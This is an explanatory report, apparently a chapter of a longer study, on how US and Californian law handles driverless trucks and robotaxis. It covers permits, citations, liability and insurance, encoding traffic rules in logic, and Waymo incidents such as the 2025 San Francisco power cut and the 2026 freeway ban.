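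The cost could have become much larger as the fleet grew. In April 2026 Aurora had 109 heavy trucks and expected to have more than 200 with Level 4 systems by the end of the year, and possibly thousands within five years. Putting an observer in every cab would cancel most of the saving from removing the driver. Roadside crews would be cheaper on a busy route. If a crew could cover ten miles in either direction within the time limit, the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need 12 crews on duty. That would be too expensive for five trucks but might add little to the cost of running five hundred. In practice more crews would be needed, because they take time to set off and may have to turn round at the next exit.

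The rule could therefore have made driverless freight take longer to become profitable, especially on long routes with few trucks, though it did not delay the first service. FMCSA removed the problem before Aurora's fleet was large enough to show how serious it would have been.

### Inspections and driving hours

Staff at a terminal can more easily take over other duties written for truckers. Before setting off, a driver must be satisfied that parts such as the brakes, tyres, lights and trailer coupling are in good order. A mechanic can check these before a driverless truck leaves, as long as regulators accept the mechanic's judgment in place of the driver's. Unlike a breakdown, a trip starts at a place and time the company chooses.

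Cargo checks are harder because some of them take place during the trip. The driver must normally inspect the load within the first 50 miles, then again every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first. A sealed trailer that the driver has orders not to open is exempt. A driverless truck could therefore haul a sealed load of parcels without stopping for inspections, but one carrying steel pipes on a flatbed would need to stop where somebody could check the straps.

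Roadside inspections also rely on a person in the truck to hand over documents and work the lights and brakes. In 2022 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of the agencies that inspect trucks, approved an alternative for automated trucks. Specially trained company staff inspect the truck before it leaves and at set intervals on the way, and it may not leave with a defect. While moving, the truck signals to officers that it has passed, so it can skip routine inspection stops. Officers may still stop it if they see an immediate danger. This makes inspections more predictable, but it relies on the company's staff being honest and thorough.

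Limits on driving hours could give driverless trucks an advantage. A human driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours, within a 14-hour window, before taking 10 hours off. A thousand-mile trip at 65 mph takes more than 15 hours, so a driver working alone has to take that break along the way. If the limits apply only to people, a driverless truck can keep going, stopping only for fuel and checks. Much of this advantage disappears as long as an observer has to ride along, because the observer needs rest too.

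The Department of Transportation supported that reading in 2018, when it said in guidance that FMCSA would no longer assume a truck's driver was always human or on board. But guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation. FMCSA was already working on a general rule for automated trucks when it refused the beacon request in 2024, and the department's September 2026 strategy again set out plans for driverless-truck regulations, according to Lockridge.

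## Who gets the licence, the ticket and the bill for a crash?

When software drives, the company behind it usually takes the driver's place in law. In California, the company needs permits instead of a licence, gets a notice instead of a traffic ticket, and pays for crashes through its own insurance or funds. The permits have delayed some paid services. No company appears to have postponed a launch because police couldn't write a ticket or because courts hadn't settled who pays for a crash.

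### What a driving licence does

A driving licence shows that its holder has passed a test and lets police identify the driver, and the state can take it away from a bad driver. When software drives, something else must serve each of these purposes.

A person who passes one short road test may drive an ordinary car almost anywhere, on the assumption that the skill carries over from one place to another. Regulators don't assume this about software, so a permit usually covers only stated places and conditions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to apply again before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. A new version of the software isn't on that list, though it could change the driving more than a new vehicle model would.

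Identification is easier. The number plate can be traced to the owner, the registration card marks the car as autonomous, and a driverless car must be able to show or send its owner's or operator's details after a crash.

The state can also suspend a company's permit. This is a much blunter penalty than suspending one person's licence because it takes all the company's cars off the road, including those that drove safely, although cars with the same software may well have the same fault. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Since 2026, the DMV's rules have also let it cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. The bar on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 was one of these milder restrictions.

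### California's sequence of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and other hired cars, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, rides in test vehicles must be free, and a company needs deployment permits from both agencies to charge fares.

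| Permission | Agency | When Waymo got it | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | 2014 | – |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | October 2018 | About 4 years |
| Deployment | DMV | September 2021 | About 3 years |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | CPUC | February 2022 | 5 months |
| Free rides without a driver | CPUC | November 2022 | 9 months |
| Paid rides without a driver | CPUC | August 2023 | 9 months |

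When Waymo got its deployment permit, the DMV relied heavily on the company's own certifications. According to the California DMV (2021), an applicant had to describe where its vehicles could operate, certify that they could obey traffic law, and state that it considered them safe. It also needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, and a plan for dealing with the police. The CPUC asked for a passenger safety plan for driverless rides, and for quarterly reports.

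The CPUC's two reviews of Waymo's applications took just under a year in total, much less than the nine-year sequence suggests. Waymo applied on 11 November 2021 to offer paid rides with a safety driver, answered follow-up questions in January and got the permit on 28 February 2022, after 109 days, according to the CPUC (2022). The application for paid driverless rides took 241 days, from December 2022 to August 2023, according to the CPUC's record of filings.

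Much of the remaining time probably went on development. Waymo got a driverless testing permit in October 2018 but didn't carry its own employees around San Francisco without a safety driver until March 2022. The first permit covered only suburbs farther south, so Waymo needed an extension to test in the city. But Waymo also didn't open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until October 2020, though Arizona had no comparable sequence of permits.

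California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that require more evidence. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy vehicles 500,000. The requirement for light vehicles is easy to meet, since fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish in ten days. It is also a weak test of safety, because human drivers in the areas that IIHS studied had one police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles. A system that crashed twice as often would probably still complete 50,000 miles without a crash.

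The new rules therefore depend more on the safety case, which the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover, among other things, cybersecurity, remote staff and how the company investigates incidents. The DMV can have outside experts review it, and also receives data on crashes, sudden braking and stalled vehicles. An official still has to judge whether the argument is convincing, which is harder than marking a road test.

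### Texas mostly takes the company's word

Until 2026 a company could run driverless vehicles in Texas without a special state permit. Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law that took effect in late May 2026, requires operators to have an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and a camera on board, according to ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

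To get the authorisation, a company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, and have the required insurance. It must also have a plan for emergencies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects this requirement to robotaxis that had blocked first responders. Texas sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't ask for the kind of safety case that California requires.

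A Texas authorisation is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle drives well. Its main use is that the state can restrict, suspend or revoke it. The public can file complaints on the department's website. California's approach in 2021 was fairly similar, although companies there had to go through a testing programme first.

### The traffic stop with nobody to cite

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody inside. The department said on Facebook that it couldn't issue a ticket and joked that its citation books had no box for "robot". Officers reported the mistake to Waymo instead.

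A Californian traffic ticket is a written notice to appear in court, which the driver normally signs, but a driverless car has no driver to sign it. Parking tickets avoid this problem because they go to the vehicle's owner. The Washington Post reported that Waymo's cars received 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024. For moving violations, Arizona's governor ordered in 2018 that the company operating a driverless vehicle could receive the citation. California's legislature chose a different solution.

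### What an officer does now

Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a stop sign in front of a patrol car. The officer stops the taxi, confirms that it was driving itself, and writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The officer then leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene.

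The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. If the driving looked dangerous, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the limit to 24 hours. An officer who sees a violation but doesn't stop the car must send copies to the company and the DMV. The DMV can then ask for video, sensor data and a record of how the software steered and braked.

The notice carries no fine. According to FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company may dispute what happened. Critics complain that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that gets a notice or fails to pass one on, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. The DMV's 2026 rules partly address this. The DMV can suspend a permit if a company breaks the reporting rules or ignores a request for information, but the rules don't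 set a number of notices that triggers a penalty. By contrast, a human driver in California risks a licence suspension after four points in a year.

This may still be a better deterrent than a ticket. A fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a company like Waymo, but losing permission to use freeways would cost it a great deal. A run of similar notices could also help the DMV find a software fault that affects thousands of cars. The system's weakness is that after a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation.

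### Fines for blocking emergency responders

California also added a financial penalty for stalled driverless taxis. The governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, after driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews several times. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) contains the final text, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028.

The law requires companies to send a "local incident technician" immediately when a car crashes and blocks the road, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to move the car by hand or tow it. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure to meet these dispatch duties, and up to $10,000 per vehicle if a commercial driverless car obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. City and county lawyers bring the cases, and their city or county keeps the money.

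Companies must also have enough remote staff and network capacity to respond immediately when their cars need help. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, so a person who actually drives the car still needs an ordinary licence. The text that the governor signed does not require at least one remote worker for every three taxis, although GovBuddy's summary lists that minimum.

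*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, lists police and firefighters' organisations among the supporters. The sponsor was SEIU California, a labour union, and the law's findings mention lost transport jobs as well as safety. Before the bill passed, Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that it would add rigid requirements to rules the DMV had developed through three rounds of public comment. The law partly overlaps with existing DMV requirements. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a request. But the technicians can also move a disabled car, which can't be done by telephone.

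The technicians could make small services noticeably more expensive. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If each costs $80,000 a year, the total is $400,000, or $8,000 per taxi in a fleet of 50. For a fleet of 1,000 that needed five on duty at a time, the cost would be $2,000 per taxi. Companies can share the cost by using contractors, including some towing firms, but the law could still delay when a service in a smaller city becomes viable.

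### Why negligence law looks for a careless driver

Most claims after a crash between ordinary cars rely on negligence. The injured person must show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful person would, and so caused the injury. That someone is usually a driver, because most crashes happen when a driver does something careless, such as looking at a phone. Software can't be careless in this sense, so the claimant has to show that a person responsible for the software was careless, or ask the court to judge the software's driving as if a person had done it.

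A 2018 lawsuit could have tested the second approach. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors over a collision with a Cruise test car in San Francisco, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. GM accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, but denied that it was to blame. The parties settled that year, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

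Product liability is the other main route. The claimant must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The state's supreme court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps claimants, though they may still need an expert to explain what the software did.

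Both routes can apply to the same crash if there is still a driver. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. The case is of little help in predicting how a jury would treat a driverless taxi, because only the company or another road user could be held responsible for the share assigned here to the driver.

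Criminal law has a wider gap. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Without a safety driver in the car, they would have had no driver to charge.

### One crash by both routes

A car turns left across the path of a cyclist riding straight through a green light. The cyclist breaks a leg and loses $80,000 in medical bills and wages. It was getting dark and the bicycle had no lamp, so the cyclist was 20% to blame and can recover $64,000.

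If a person was driving, the case is fairly simple. California law requires a driver turning left to give way, and a driver who breaks such a safety law is presumed negligent without a good excuse. A witness or a dashcam video may be enough to prove the violation. Collecting the money may be harder, because California's minimum insurance covers only $30,000 for one injured person. The cyclist might have to pursue the driver for the other $34,000.

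If the car was a driverless taxi and the cyclist brings a product liability claim, the money is available but the proof costs more. The cyclist's lawyer has to show that something in the design, such as the way the software predicted the bicycle's path, caused the collision. The DMV requires the car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash and keep it for three years, and a court can order the company to hand it over, but experts still have to interpret it. If they cost $50,000, the cyclist has $14,000 left before paying the lawyer.

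The cyclist's lawyer would therefore probably claim negligence as well, arguing that the company is liable for an illegal turn just as a human driver would be. The company might settle, since defending its software in court would cost more than $64,000 and it might have to reveal how the software works. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed making this simpler route explicit by holding the software to a human driver's duty of care and making the manufacturer pay when the software breaches it.

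Someone with a catastrophic injury is much better off suing the company than a typical driver. The human driver who first hit the pedestrian in Cruise's 2023 crash fled, while Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune. Most drivers' insurance would cover far less.

### How insurance adapts

Robotaxi fleets fit existing insurance quite well, because the owner, the operator and the developer are often the same company. California's $5 million requirement is a simple adaptation of the rule that drivers must be able to pay for the harm they cause. Insurers can base a fleet's premium on its own claims, as they do for bus fleets.

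Privately owned driverless cars will be harder to fit into existing rules. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to base the price of personal car insurance mainly on the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Of these, only mileage makes sense for a car that always drives itself.

Britain has tried to spare crash victims from having to prove that a self-driving car was defective. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes a crash while driving itself pays the injured person first, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist would still need to show that the car caused the crash, but any dispute over the software would be between the insurer and the manufacturer. Britain has not yet tried this on a large scale.

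The European Union has instead made product liability claims easier. A directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

### Which gaps have delayed a launch

Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco almost three years before Californian police could give its cars a notice. The question in Nilsson's case was also still open when the paid rides began. Unsettled liability didn't stop the service, though it may have made investors or insurers more cautious in ways that launch dates don't reflect.

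The CPUC's permits did cause delays. When Waymo applied to charge passengers in San Francisco, it could already carry them without a driver. The 241-day review therefore delayed paid rides, and perhaps Waymo's growth, but not its driverless service. The city opposed the permit and later challenged it in court. A California appeal court upheld the CPUC's decision in 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

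San Diego may have waited longer for its first rides. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion there in 2025 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026, added to its application in May and got approval on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). It opened 18 days later. If the review had taken 54 days, as it did for Waymo's 2025 expansion, approval would have come in March. The permit could therefore have delayed the opening by up to about five months, but probably by less. The application also covered a new vehicle, and Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa on the same day, which suggests that it was working to a national schedule.

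California banned autonomous trucks and other autonomous vehicles over 10,001 pounds until the DMV's new rules of April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). By then, Aurora had been running driverless trucks in Texas for a year. A company must still complete at least 100,000 driverless test miles in California before it can deploy trucks there, so the ban will affect launch dates for some time after its repeal. California chose to exclude heavy trucks when it wrote its driverless rules in 2018, so the ban wasn't left over from a time when every truck had a driver.

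## What do traffic rules, road signs and police officers ask of a driver?

Drivers need judgement to follow traffic law. They must choose a reasonable speed, work out which lane a row of cones has closed, and obey a police officer who waves them through a red light. Governments don't have to repeal these rules before driverless cars can operate, because software may follow them too. But many of the instructions are incomplete, and people fill the gaps from experience. In the California incidents that have caused Waymo the most trouble, its service mostly failed at things a competent driver does, though the state of the road made some of the mistakes easier to make.

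### Rules that leave the driver to judge

California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A driver going 65 mph in thick fog can break this law even where the posted limit is 65.

Engineers can turn part of this rule into arithmetic. The distance a car travels while reacting and braking should not exceed the distance visible ahead. Suppose fog cuts visibility to 40 metres and the software takes half a second to react. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is just under 40 mph. If a wet road reduces that braking rate to 3, the highest safe speed is about 31 mph.

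This leaves out whatever the car can't see. A careful driver slows down beside parked cars outside a school because a child might run out, and a court might find 25 mph unreasonable there even if the lane ahead was clear. The company has to decide how likely a hidden child must be before the car slows down, and how much it should slow. Legislatures never had to choose such numbers, because juries could judge each case afterwards.

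Drivers also need judgement to apply exceptions. A solid centre line normally means that drivers must keep to their own side, but many traffic codes let them cross it to pass an obstruction. A broken-down lorry is an obstruction and a queue at a red light isn't, but a delivery van that may leave in a minute is harder to classify. Britain's Highway Code is more precise about some cases, letting drivers cross the line if the road is clear to pass a cycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Software can measure a vehicle's speed much more easily than it can decide whether a van is an obstruction.

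A car that never crossed the lane line would be stuck behind a broken-down lorry until someone towed the lorry away. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a solution called a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane, for example, and the software breaks a lower rule only when it can't otherwise satisfy a higher one. But the ranking is itself a legal judgement, and an engineer will decide whether saving the passengers ten minutes justifies crossing the line if no regulator does.

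### One rule, from text to logic

To check traffic rules by computer, researchers often write them in temporal logic, a notation for saying that something must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. Manas and colleagues list projects that have done this for parts of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention, including rules on safe following distances, overtaking and right of way at junctions.

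Take a rule found in Chinese law, that a driver must not overtake while the vehicle ahead is signalling left. The terms need measurable definitions before a computer can apply it. A vehicle might count as "ahead" if it is in the same lane and within 50 metres, and as "signalling left" if its left indicator has flashed in the last second. "Overtaking" might begin when the car's wheels cross the lane line to pass. The rule then becomes:

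*Always: if a vehicle is ahead and signalling left, the car is not overtaking it.*

In symbols, this is G((*ahead* ∧ *left signal*) → ¬*overtaking*), where G means "at all times", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A program can check a recorded trip against this condition, and a car's planning software can reject any path that would break it.

The condition is still too crude. If the other driver starts signalling just after the car has pulled out to overtake, the car immediately breaks the rule, even though it did nothing careless. One fix is to ban only starting to overtake, and to add a separate duty to drop back when there is room. The car can also misread hazard lights. If something hides a van's right-hand lamp, the flashing left one looks like a turn signal, and the car may wait behind a parked van. Each fix adds definitions and thresholds that aren't in the statute, and a lawyer could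 dispute any of them.

A variant called signal temporal logic also measures by how much a car kept or broke a rule. If the required gap is 25 metres, a car that leaves 30 metres has a margin of 5, and one that leaves 20 has a margin of minus 5. The margin is useful for vague duties, such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, once someone has defined "sufficient".

### Finding the rule that applies

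Experts take a long time to write out a whole traffic code in this way, and they have to revise their version when the law changes. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tried to automate part of the work with a language model. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 labels for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection" or "work zone".

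For each pair of provision and label, the model predicted whether the provision described a scene with that feature. The researchers left the model itself unchanged, but trained a short string of numbers for each label, called an anchor, to help the model recognise it. A car can then label the scene around it and retrieve every provision whose conditions the scene fully meets. The model then sorts the retrieved provisions into things the car must do and things it must not do.

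Without the anchors, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. For example, it tended to attach "intersection" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights. With the anchors, 76% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it still found 95% of the correct labels.

Jian and colleagues then tested the full method on 896 distinct combinations of features, drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenes. They scored the model's requirements from 0 to 1, based on how many words matched requirements they had written by hand. The method scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, about twice as high as the best alternatives. Shared words are a loose measure of legal accuracy, since "must yield" and "must not yield" differ by only one word. The researchers used a small model throughout, so a larger one might need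 less help.

The small model did well on questions from the Chinese driving licence exam but badly when it had to work out a driver's duties in a real scene. A good score on a written test therefore doesn't necessarily show that software can apply the rules it has stored.

Jian and colleagues used their method to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions in a national competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. These were research systems, so the rates are weak evidence about Waymo's cars. But the researchers suggest an explanation that could apply more widely, which is that many systems represent other road users mainly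 as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. Such a system could detect an ambulance and avoid hitting it, but still break the law by failing to give way.

### Lines, cones and waving arms

Lane markings are among the simplest instructions on the road, but they can be unclear. They wear away, disappear under snow and become hard to see when low sun shines on wet asphalt. After a road crew moves a lane, the old line may remain visible beside the new one. People then follow the car in front or the general direction of the road. Software can do this too, but it has to determine when the other cars are a more reliable guide than the paint.

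Temporary signs often rely on words. "Road closed to through traffic" means that drivers may enter only if their destination is on that road, so a driverless taxi has to check whether its own destination is there. A crew may also leave a sign standing after the work has finished, or turn it sideways to cancel it.

The meaning of traffic cones depends on their arrangement. One cone by a kerb may mark a pothole or mean nothing, while twenty in a slanting line close a lane. Crews move cones as the work progresses and leave gaps for their own vehicles. Software can identify every cone correctly and still mistake such a gap for an open lane.

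Flaggers and police officers are even harder for the software to interpret. A flagger may hold a paddle that reads "stop" while waving one driver through. An officer at a junction can overrule the traffic light, and the software has to work out whether a gesture is for its car or the one behind. People use eye contact for this, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty. The software must also distinguish an officer directing traffic from a pedestrian in a bright jacket waving to a friend.

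When traffic lights fail in California, drivers must treat the junction as a four-way stop, where whoever arrives first goes first. This works well with a few cars, but in heavy traffic drivers edge forward to negotiate who goes next, and a car that waits for an undisputed turn may wait a long time.

### What the road can tell a car directly

The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets the national rules for American road signs, signals and markings. Its eleventh edition, published in December 2023, was the first to include a part on automated vehicles. The manual suggests six-inch lane lines on fast roads, where four inches had long been common, and continuous markings where a work zone shifts traffic sideways. It also recommends electronic signs that refresh quickly, because a camera can catch a slower sign between flickers and record it as partly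 blank. Road agencies are asked to consider these measures but don't have to adopt them. Most would also help human drivers, especially older ones.

With digital work-zone data, an autonomous car does not have to interpret cones. The Work Zone Data Exchange, a format that the US Department of Transportation developed with road agencies, lets an agency publish the location of a closure, the lanes affected and the hours of work. A taxi company could then route its cars around the closure. But crews start late, finish early and move, which can make the published details wrong. Arrow boards that transmit their position when switched on would make the data more reliable.

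Radio can carry instructions from the roadside to a vehicle. A transmitter at a junction can broadcast the colour of each light and the seconds until it changes, which would help a car whose camera faces the setting sun. Radio can also warn of a closure around a bend before the car's sensors could detect the cones.

Little of this equipment is in place. A few dozen American agencies were publishing work-zone data by the mid-2020s, but coverage was uneven. In August 2024 the department set a goal of having the radios at a quarter of the junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. Agencies also had reason to hesitate, because in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission took away more than half of the radio spectrum reserved for the purpose and ordered a change of technology that made much of the early equipment obsolete.

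Waymo does without most of this equipment. It says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it has always developed its system for "the world as it is", including when infrastructure fails. This makes commercial sense, because a taxi that needed radio signals could serve only the junctions that had them, and a taxi that can manage without them gains little from using them. Waymo also makes its own detailed maps. But if the largest operator doesn't need the equipment, cities have less reason to buy it, and cars continue to lack a second source of information for the rare cases when their sensors or software make mistakes. In its September 2026 strategy, the department expects automated vehicles to cope with existing roads, so this is unlikely to change soon.

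### The December 2025 power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. More than 130,000 residents lost power, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and by its count they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the company's early deployment. The outage produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for responses.

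A queue like this can grow quickly even when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait 12 minutes. Each stopped car also blocks others, which may then need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggests that staff may have had to free particular cars first to clear the rest.

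Waymo's cars had almost 1,600 stoppages across the city, The Voice of San Francisco reports. That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere or more than once. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire on Grant Avenue. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

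One could blame the road, because so many signals had failed that people were overwhelmed too. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. The Drive reports that one passenger thought the car was confused because so many pedestrians were crossing wherever they liked. But connected traffic lights would have helped little, since a roadside radio without a backup battery would have lost power along with the light.

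The case against Waymo is stronger. Its software already contained the right rule, and the cars usually applied it. They stopped because the company had made them depend on staff who couldn't keep up in an emergency that affected the whole fleet. The engineer Philip Koopman called this a failure of operational management, not of software, according to Fortune (2025). Smith also criticizes how the cars waited. A Level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and he says a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

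Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company and city officials agreed that operators rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars. Waymo has since been giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests for advice in the next blackout, but it won't help a car that still needs advice if the mobile network fails too.

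### The Fourth of July jams

Robotaxis also contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The jams and the power cut turned some residents against cars they had once welcomed. On 28 July, Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city, backed a bill in Congress to control how automated vehicles behave around first responders (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

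Holiday fireworks bring closed streets, crowds walking in the road and officers directing traffic, but unlike a power cut, they happen on a known date. An operator can therefore reduce the number of cars nearby in advance, though it would need the city's closure plans to do this well. If a car gets stuck because the city put out barriers without publishing the closure, better data could have prevented it. If it stops because it can't follow an officer's gestures or find a way through a crowd, the driving system is at fault, since ordinary taxi drivers deal with both every year.

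### California takes Waymo off the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. Cars began returning to the freeways at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

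The repair lasted about 14 weeks. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights flashing to hold back the traffic behind them, often so a crew can clear something from the road. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

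On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November. It covers the company's permits for both driverless testing and deployment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

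Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and stressed that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and no car had hit anything (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rides on ordinary streets continue, as do freeway tests with a trained employee at the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV had given no timetable by 18 November.

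Work zones confuse human drivers too. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, most of them in ordinary cars and trucks. Broadcasting the closure by radio might have kept all three cars out. But California's transport department already publishes planned lane closures online, so Waymo may have had some warning of where crews would be working.

Most of this is hard to blame on the road. Drivers often meet cones on freeways, and a competent driver doesn't enter a closed lane where people are working. Waymo had known about the problem since spring and had already issued a recall to fix it. Three cars also made the same mistake in one place, which suggests a shared software fault that a single driver couldn't correct by being more careful. The traffic break is a slightly better excuse, because it has no sign and many drivers seldom see one. But a driver who had never heard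 of one would still usually hesitate to overtake a police car with its lights flashing.

Technology is therefore the main cause of the delay, although a legal order imposed the restriction. Under the three-date test, California permitted freeway driving before the system was ready for freeway work zones, then withdrew permission. The order may still be broader than necessary, because it also bars driverless Waymos from freeways without roadworks. This sends them onto city streets, where trips take longer and there are more pedestrians. A ban covering only roads with active work would have avoided this, but it would have depended on accurate data about where crews were working.

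### How a car should behave at an emergency scene

The federal regulator NHTSA (2026) raised the same weakness on 8 July 2026, when it wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Its administrator, Morrison, cited cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The agency planned to meet developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that didn't address significant safety concerns.

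The letter sets no standard that a car could pass or fail, but the planned federal standards for driving competence would. In July Morrison said NHTSA would start by asking the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" to require and how to test them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency is also drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, which Lurie supports, would go further by requiring NHTSA to set minimum standards for dealing with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

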